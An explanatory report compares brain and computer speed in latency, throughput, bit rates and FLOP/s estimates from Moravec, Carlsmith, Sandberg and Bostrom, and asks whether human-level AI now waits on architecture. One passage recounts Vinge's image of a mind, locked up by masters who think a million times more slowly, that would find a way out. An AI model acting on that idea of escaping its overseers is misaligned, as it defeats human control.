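# Whether computers are already faster than the human brain, and whether human-level AI now depends on architecture rather than hardware

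## The claim and the terms it depends on

People often argue that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) no longer has to wait for faster computers, because processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, already run faster than the human brain. On this view, the only thing missing is the right architecture, meaning the design of the AI system rather than the machine it runs on.

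The argument is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950), who proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation, noted that the machine parts most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This left a margin for speed lost elsewhere, so he thought machines were probably already fast enough and the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". However, he guessed that a convincing machine would need up to 10^9 (a billion) binary digits of storage, a hundred times the 10^7 he thought practicable at the time.

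John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reasoned that whenever people beat computers at a task, or computers need a huge amount of calculation to keep up, the programmers have not understood the mental mechanisms the task requires.

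Turing and McCarthy wrote about programming where people now tend to write about architecture. Today's critics have a particular design in mind, the large language model, which underlies chatbots and learns by predicting the next word of a text. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, doubts that this design will lead to human-like intelligence, and quotes Chollet's complaint that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for something like human-level AI.

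One reply to the argument is that nobody can design a mind without first mapping and understanding the brain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made this case in a 2011 magazine article. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, summarizes the article in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. According to the summary, they held that the software for human-level AI must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought the detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

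The bird comparison is good, but it also supports the other side, since engineers built aeroplanes without simulating birds. This reply depends on whether building AI from scratch is a real option. McCarthy thought it was, and wrote that AI need not keep to methods found in living things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimistic forecast Allen and Greaves were attacking, agreed with them that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and looked to the brain itself as the source for the software. They disagreed largely about how fast neuroscience would advance.

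The other reply, made by Moravec (1998) in *Power and Presence*, is that growth in computing power still sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and voice recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processor speed obviously limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought missing knowledge was the obstacle, and faster chips might not help with those.

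Moravec answered with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary computer, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI becomes possible once a researcher's machine passes a certain power. With suitable starting numbers, that happens in year 20. If half the researchers are fired and their salaries are spent on doubling the power of everyone else's machines, it happens in year 19. With only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, the machines are ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. So even in Moravec's model, researchers have to find the design, and computing power determines when their search can succeed. Dettmers (2015) gives the historical example of sound ideas for neural networks from the 1990s that became practical only with graphics chips, which do many calculations at once.

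### Four meanings of "speed"

Whether computers are already faster than the human brain depends on what "speed" means. The word has at least four meanings here, and even a pocket calculator can be ahead of the brain on one and far behind it on another.

The first measure of speed is latency, the time that one step or one signal takes from start to finish. In a sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer given after about 30 seconds is 105621, which is 100 too low. A calculator shows the correct sum, 105721, as soon as someone presses the equals key. Its switches act far faster than nerve cells, and on this measure computers overtook the brain decades ago.

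Throughput is the total work that all the parts of a system do per second, so many slow parts working at once can have a higher throughput than one fast part. A pocket calculator has one small processor that does one operation at a time, while the brain has tens of billions of cells working in parallel. Estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second vary widely, but all serious ones are far above what a pocket calculator can do.

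Moving data is a separate limit. Memory bandwidth is the amount of stored data that can reach the processing units each second, and processors that share a job must also pass data among themselves. Processing units sit idle when data cannot reach them in time, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder then named Open Philanthropy. A calculator holds only a few numbers, so it has almost nothing to move. In 1992, Moravec ran a robot program on a machine of 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program had to line up two separate maps repeatedly, and although Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements, delays in passing data held it to about 40 million instructions per second, only twice the 20 million his desktop computer managed.

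Most people care about the rate of useful output, meaning how much finished work of the kind they want comes out per hour. This depends on the software as much as on the machine. A calculator does more sums per hour than any person but cannot write a sonnet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes calculators as superhuman but narrow. At the other extreme, Mukunda (2026) reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI announced its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had been stuck on this question about the equations of fluid flow since the 1930s. Nobody could have predicted the 88-hour figure from the speed of the chips alone.

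Processors are faster than the brain in latency, but this does little to support the argument, because it was already true of machines that could only add and multiply. The argument also requires today's machines to match the brain in throughput and to move data fast enough to use that throughput. They may well do so, but showing it requires measurements in defined units.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

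A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a main body, branching fibres (dendrites) that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The cell keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside its membrane, which produces a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its far ends.

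Those ends form synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike can cause the sending cell to release chemicals that drift across a narrow gap, attach to the receiving cell and nudge its voltage up or down. An upward nudge makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire its own spike, and a downward nudge makes it less likely. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of the nudge as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the two cells' past activity, and much of what people call learning seems to consist of these changes.

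The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many cells of other kinds. The number of synapses is less certain. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collects fall between 10^14 and 10^15, or about 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Neurons also signal in other ways, including through chemicals that spread widely and direct electrical contacts, and the other cells may take part too. Estimates of the brain's operations differ so much partly because it is unclear how much of this a machine would have to copy.

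### FLOPs, and the difference between training and running

The usual unit of computer work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, which the machine stores in a form like scientific notation (such as 3.2 × 10^5). FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations done each second. A FLOP/s figure for the brain estimates how much arithmetic per second would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks, and does not assume that neurons do arithmetic.

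Most current AI consists of artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain. An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. With 1,000 inputs, this takes about 2,000 FLOP. A network has many of these neurons arranged in layers, and its abilities depend on its weights.

A program sets the network's weights automatically, in a process called training. The network starts with more or less random weights and receives an example, such as a photograph. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats this with the next example, often billions of times. Running the network means using the finished weights on new inputs.

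Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. On a computer sustaining 10^12 FLOP/s, classifying the picture would take a hundredth of a second and training the network would take nearly four months.

Hardware is the physical machine, and software is the instructions and stored numbers that determine what the machine does. Trained weights complicate this distinction because they are software, but producing them takes hardware. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain at a similar cost, and adds that human-level AI also needs human-level software. A machine could meet that definition and still be much too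 small to train that software.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and reckoned that sixty people working at that rate might finish the program in fifty years, which comes to roughly the billion digits of the storage estimate. Since "some more expeditious method seems desirable", Turing suggested writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. Learning eventually worked for the board game Go. In 2007 McCarthy still blamed the weakness of Go programs on poor understanding of how people play. A decade later DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing 4.9 million games against itself. It needed both a good learning method and enough computing to play all those games, so people who stress architecture and people who stress hardware can both cite it as evidence.

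The argument therefore has a gap between its two steps. If the missing design comes only from very large training runs, then a shortage of software is partly a shortage of computing power. Defenders can reply that the right architecture would learn from far less data. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, similarly says that a truly intelligent system should not have to learn from the entire internet.

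### What counts as human-level

In this report, human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do. This is close to McCarthy's description of the field's ultimate aim, which is programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. The definition covers what a system can do and leaves open whether it would be conscious or work the way a brain does.

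Companies use other definitions, which 吴 (2026) compares in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on a Chinese business site. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. DeepMind grades systems on five levels by how well and how broadly they perform. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

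The choice of definition can settle the dispute without any evidence about chips or brains. If Huang is right, no architecture is missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI even earlier, to the first large language models, because they could attempt almost any task put to them in words. Bach asks for a system that learns and reasons better than people do from less reading, a standard that current designs fail almost by definition.

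GPT-6 Astra's results are mixed when the standard is nearly all mental work. It scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. Scores can also vary with the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. The same Astra model scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who counts the adapter as part of the AI will find less missing from the architecture than someone who judges the model alone.

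## Signal speed and the pace of thought

Computers have much lower latency than the brain. A spike lasts about a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and the neuron then needs a moment to recover, so most neurons cannot fire more than a few hundred times a second. Transistors, the electronic switches that make up a processor, turn on or off in well under a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Processors run at a few billion clock ticks a second. A single transistor could switch faster than that, but a signal has to pass through a chain of them in each tick.

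Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres, which are thick and have a fatty insulating sheath, carry spikes at up to roughly 100 metres a second, while thin bare fibres carry them at about one metre a second. An electrical signal in a cable travels at about 200 million metres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light. Signals in the very narrow wires inside a chip are slower, but still much faster than those in any nerve.

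People often say that electronics is a million times faster than the brain. The number comes from comparing a spike of about a millisecond with a clock tick of about a nanosecond. Signals also travel about two million times faster in cables than in the fastest nerve fibres, so people easily confuse the two ratios. Both ratios compare elementary events and don't measure how long a finished thought takes. Sometimes the million is only a supposition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, chose the number to argue that such a prisoner would find a way out.

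A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, and a spike takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel that far on the fastest kind of nerve fibre. A signal in a cable travels 300 kilometres in the same time. An AI system can therefore fill a whole building and still have shorter delays between its parts than the brain has, even with some time lost in network switches.

Distance seems to have been a problem for brains. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but the timing of their rhythms (regular waves of activity across many neurons) hardly changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki and two colleagues think a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the longer paths. Buzsáki has also suggested that muscles set the pace. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles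 within similar time windows whatever the size of the brain. If he is right, brains are slow partly because bodies are, and computers don't have that constraint.

### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to reason about how the brain must work. A person can recognise a face or name a picture in about half a second. A neuron needs around five milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and pass on the result. Half a second therefore allows about 100 such steps in a row, and the eye and mouth take up some of that time.

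Nobody knows how to recognise a face in 100 simple operations done one after another. A later restatement of the argument, *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, notes that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were much less general than people. So the brain must do a huge number of operations at once, in different neurons, at each step. The same timings imply that one neuron can send another only a few bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). That is too little for complicated messages, so the important information has to be in the pattern of connections.

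Later evidence fits both conclusions. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites measurements of about two bits per spike across many species. It also discusses AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons. AlexNet's eight main layers run one after another, so it recognises a picture in about eight large parallel steps.

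The argument applies only to quick recognition. Someone who thinks about a chess move for three minutes has time for about 36,000 five-millisecond steps, which is enough for long chains of reasoning.

The same count can be made for a language model. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token it passes numbers through all its layers in order, and it cannot start on the next token until it has finished the previous one. In a model with 100 layers (GPT-3, from 2020, had 96), each token takes about as many sequential steps as Feldman and Ballard allowed for recognising a face. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, it does 100 × 100 = 10,000 layer-steps in that second, while the brain has time for about 200 neural steps. The model is ahead by a factor of 50, far less than a million.

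A computer's parts are a million times faster than neurons, but the computer can be only tens of times faster step for step, mostly because of the work inside each layer. One layer-step takes a tenth of a millisecond, which is 200,000 clock cycles on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip uses those cycles to fetch the layer's weights from memory and do up to billions of multiplications on a limited number of arithmetic units. In the brain, every synapse does its own work where it is. The comparison is rough, since a layer does several things in sequence and a real neuron may do more in five milliseconds than an artificial one does in a layer.

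### Ten bits a second

None of this measures how fast a person gets things done. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated that people doing a task make choices at a rate of about 10 bits per second.

The method comes from information theory. If a person could do any of 1,024 equally likely things in the next second, then seeing which one happens gives 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from 1,024. When some actions are likelier than others, the average information is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all of them. Predictable behaviour therefore carries less information. Which differences count depends on the task. In typing, hitting a different key changes the text, but holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, so Zheng and Meister treat that difference as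 noise.

A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, compared with the five or six bits a keystroke would carry if all the keys were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability.

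The fingers might limit the typist's speed. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so Cherry took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second. Players also tend to split their time about equally between looking and moving, which would be odd if the hands were the main limit.

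Psychologists had been finding low information rates since the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that in 1952 Hick asked people to respond to one of several lights. Their reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each extra bit of choice added the same amount of time. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, and list many other tasks.

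| Task | Calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Following a talk in English | 160 words a minute, at 1 bit a character | 13 |
| StarCraft, a battle game, at its most intense | 1,000 actions a minute, at 1 bit an action | 16.7 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, at 1 bit each | 28–45 |

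Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The StarCraft figure assumes one bit per action, a value taken from English text that nobody measured for the game. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister count 36 ways to place a T-shaped piece and three to four pieces a second, and arrive at about 7 bits a second. But a choice among 36 placements carries about 5.2 bits, so their inputs give 16 to 21 bits a second.

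The information rate of speech is harder to estimate. Recordings in 17 languages gave 39 bits a second, measured by speech sounds, though Zheng and Meister say this figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. Measuring by words gives about 13, according to an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Results range from about 5 to 50, so "10 bits a second" is best read as an order of magnitude.

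The senses take in about 100 million bits for every bit a person acts on. One cone cell, a light receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9. The optic nerve has a million fibres, which can carry about 10^8 bits a second at 50 spikes a second and two bits a spike. The retina therefore compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister complains that psychologists explain such limits by competition for some neural resource but never say what the resource is.

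The estimate of about 10 bits a second measures a person's output, not how much the brain computes. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can transmit information at about the same rate, and the brain has billions of neurons.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 major joint groups with 10 possible positions each, updated ten times a second.

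That is too high, because it treats the joints as independent when they mostly move together. Zheng and Meister's method would also discard much of it as noise, since small differences in posture rarely affect the task. But staying upright is a task too, and Sauerbrei seems right that their survey misses it. In Jiang's example, a cube solver decides only a few times a second which face to turn, while grip, finger position and corrections by touch change much faster to carry out each decision. Zheng and Meister count the decisions. Sauerbrei accepts their figure for conscious tasks and calls the argument "pretty airtight".

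Another objection is that people take in far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister reply that the impression of seeing a whole scene sharply is an illusion. The eye resolves little detail away from the centre of gaze, and people do not notice because they can look directly at whatever they want to see. Anyone with a true photographic memory should also win every memory contest, but the champions' rates are unexceptional. The strongest contrary evidence they discuss is a 1970 report of one person who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days. That would require about 100 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister know of no later report that supports it.

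On learning without awareness, they cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself. But learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range instead of anywhere in 180 degrees takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. This is the weakest of their replies, because it measures only one simple statistic, and other things that brains learn unnoticed may be much more complicated. In an interview with Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister grants that fast unconscious processing is possible "in principle" but says there is no known example. Jiang also leaves open whether a faster inner stream of plans or meanings exists, since every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies.

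### People and language models on the same scale

Language models write much faster than people talk or read. A comfortable pace for a talk is 160 words a minute, and the reading rates in the table come to about 340 to 540. A chatbot running on ordinary graphics chips commonly writes around 100 tokens a second for one user. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so that is 4,500 words a minute, nearly 30 times the pace of a talk and 8 to 13 times the pace of reading. Chips built for running language models are faster still. In 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras reported about 2,100 tokens a second, or about 95,000 words a minute, from a model with 70 billion weights running on a processor the size of a dinner plate.

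At one bit per character, the ordinary chatbot produces about 375 bits a second, compared with the typist's 10. It can also write for many users at once, while people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the gap between what they sense and what they do would be smaller. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of StarCraft matches between people and machines had to limit the machines to a human rate of actions.

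Bits per second are a poor measure of useful output. A chess grandmaster who picks one of 30 legal moves after three minutes of thought has produced about five bits, or 0.03 bits a second. Someone typing a shopping list produces bits hundreds of times faster. Similarly, a model that writes 30 times as fast as a person but needs 60 attempts to get something right takes twice as long as a person who gets it right the first time, and someone still has to find the good attempt.

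### A dog's mind run very fast

In his 1993 essay, Vinge explores whether speed could amount to intelligence by imagining a dog's mind sped up enormously. He asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human kind of insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

Vinge expects that a dog's mind would not reach human insight even if it ran at very high speed, and this seems right. Extra time helps with problems that a mind could solve eventually, but a dog does not seem able to learn algebra however long it has. Vinge therefore separated "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", meaning a mind that is better in some deeper way. A fast human mind would still be formidable, since it could do years of work in minutes. Vinge added that "we might see something different"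 if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, which is in brief the argument of people who say that only the architecture is missing.

Speed may not be strictly necessary for intelligence either. Vinge mentions the possibility of a human-equivalent mind on weaker hardware that is "literally slow", much as some brain simulations already run slower than real time. Even if such a machine took a month to make a remark, the remark could still be intelligent. Vinge thought this was a far-fetched route to AI because getting the software right would probably involve many false starts. He expected human-level AI to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, so he did not share the view that hardware no longer matters.

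The dog is also an awkward test of architecture, because its brain is smaller than a human's as well as differently wired. A dog has around half a billion neurons in its cortex and a human about 16 billion, so rewiring alone might not be enough. A computer can partly make up for having fewer units with speed, because one fast unit can do the work of many slow ones in turn. This is how a chip processes a layer with billions of weights using far fewer arithmetic units. The machine must still be able to store the whole network and finish all its operations in time.

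## Operations per second in brains and in machines

A machine that does the brain's work has to match its throughput as well as its latency, and people usually state the throughput target in FLOP/s. A chip's maximum FLOP/s is the number of its arithmetic circuits times its clock speed. The brain has no such rating because neurons contain no arithmetic circuits. A person needs minutes and a vast number of spikes to multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally, while a chip does it in one FLOP, but that is a poor measure of the brain's other work.

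It is more useful to ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every mental task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. A builder might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of the steel, though a better design might need far fewer. It would make no sense to say that the steel bridge contains 100,000 bricks. Similarly, an estimate of how many FLOP/s are enough can be correct even if a computer could do the brain's work with far fewer.

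Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the 2020 report and tried four ways of getting such a number. The four methods start from the brain's individual parts, pieces of it that programs can already imitate, its energy supply, and the amount of information its cells exchange.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on adding up the work of the parts. Whatever goes on inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The commonest signal is a spike arriving at a synapse, so the sum needs three inputs:

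- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second on average.
- Each arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model.

The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The main evidence that neurons average one spike a second or less is the brain's energy use. Neurons can fire a few hundred times a second, but Lennie, in a 2003 paper that Carlsmith relies on, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

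The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for this. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated behaviour. For example, a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer allots 40 FLOP to modelling that.

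The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, requires about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane, require about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly a million FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Both totals fall within the range Carlsmith estimated from synapses.

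Learning probably does not change the total much. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Training a network as AI developers do, by making small corrections to every weight, roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. Physical rewiring is rare. In adult mice, only 3–5% of the small outgrowths that carry synapses appear or vanish in two weeks. Carlsmith also leaves out the brain's other cells, the glia. Each uses only around 3% as much energy as a neuron, so they probably do not do most of the computing.

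The sum counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is its weakest point. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With updates every millisecond, even 1 FLOP per update gives 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The sum may also be too high. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity is so closely correlated that about ten variables can describe most of it, and a program that tracked those variables might not need to model every neuron. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing, but admits that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

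### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Moravec had used a different method years earlier. He started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs could already do something similar. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot programs needed about 100 instructions to detect either one, and the eye handles about ten images a second. That gives 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second for one retina.

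In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain by scaling up from the retina, since the brain is about 100,000 times as large by volume. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his earlier estimate was ten times lower, at 10^13, only because he had scaled by the number of neurons instead.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object is heading and signals when something expected fails to appear. More recent neural networks trained to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells need about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per output cell. At that rate, a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain amounts to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, size or energy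 use, which gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith treats this only as weak evidence for a high number. Predicting the exact spikes of every cell is harder than detecting edges, and the researchers had not established how small a network could do it. It would also be surprising if Moravec was right about the computation needed to detect edges and movement, but the retina's other tasks made the total 10,000 times larger.

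Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to start from image classifiers. One efficient network, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully. Carlsmith's middle guesses of 1% of the visual cortex (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons) and a network needing 100 times as many FLOP give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and questions whether a classifier can be said to do a definite fraction of the visual cortex's work.

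Language models are now a better starting point than image classifiers because they do far more of the mental work that people do. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest at about 10^12 weights. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP. At 100 tokens a second, that makes 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and many models need less because they use only some of their weights for each token. Nobody can say what fraction of a brain such a model replaces, but the figure shows that computers can do a good deal of difficult mental work at speeds well within Carlsmith's range.

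### Energy and communication

Physics limits how many bits the brain can erase each second. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

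An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. Today's digital multiplying circuits erase many more bits during the calculation, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

The limit does not apply to a computation that keeps enough information to run backwards, because it erases nothing. In theory, such a computation could do any amount of arithmetic within the same energy budget. Engineers have found machines that work this way extremely hard to build, and the brain does not appear to be one. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the energy scale k × T to carry a bit or two of information. Several of the physicists and computer scientists whom Carlsmith consulted therefore expected the true requirement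 to be well below the limit, though not all agreed.

The remaining method estimates the brain's computing power from its internal communication, assuming that a well-designed system has a sensible balance between the two. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures communication using a standard supercomputer test in which the machine searches a large network of points and links. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows roughly 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. At the same ratio, the brain would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

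Paul Christiano, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, used the same idea and got a much lower number. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s, moves more data than the brain at both distances, so perhaps it also does more arithmetic. This method deserves the least weight of the four, because its two results are at least 100 times apart and there is no particular reason to expect brains and chips to have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

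In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These probabilities are the personal judgment of Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy and warns in the report that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers.

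### Why published figures differ so much

Other well-known estimates range from 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. The highest come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation at Oxford in 2008. They calculated the computing power needed at several levels of detail, and participants in their workshop thought the right level probably lay between the lowest and highest of the three in this table.

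| Estimate | What it counts | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier figure | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum, scaled up | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second each | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
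| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^18 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | 10^16 synaptic events a second, 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | Also the voltages and currents within each cell | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10^25 |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Moravec and Carlsmith estimated what it takes to do the brain's tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it takes to copy a brain by reproducing its workings, and Kurzweil's 10^19 is likewise for simulating a particular person's mind. A copy has to include any detail that might affect how that person thinks, while a machine that only has to do the same tasks can leave most of those details out.

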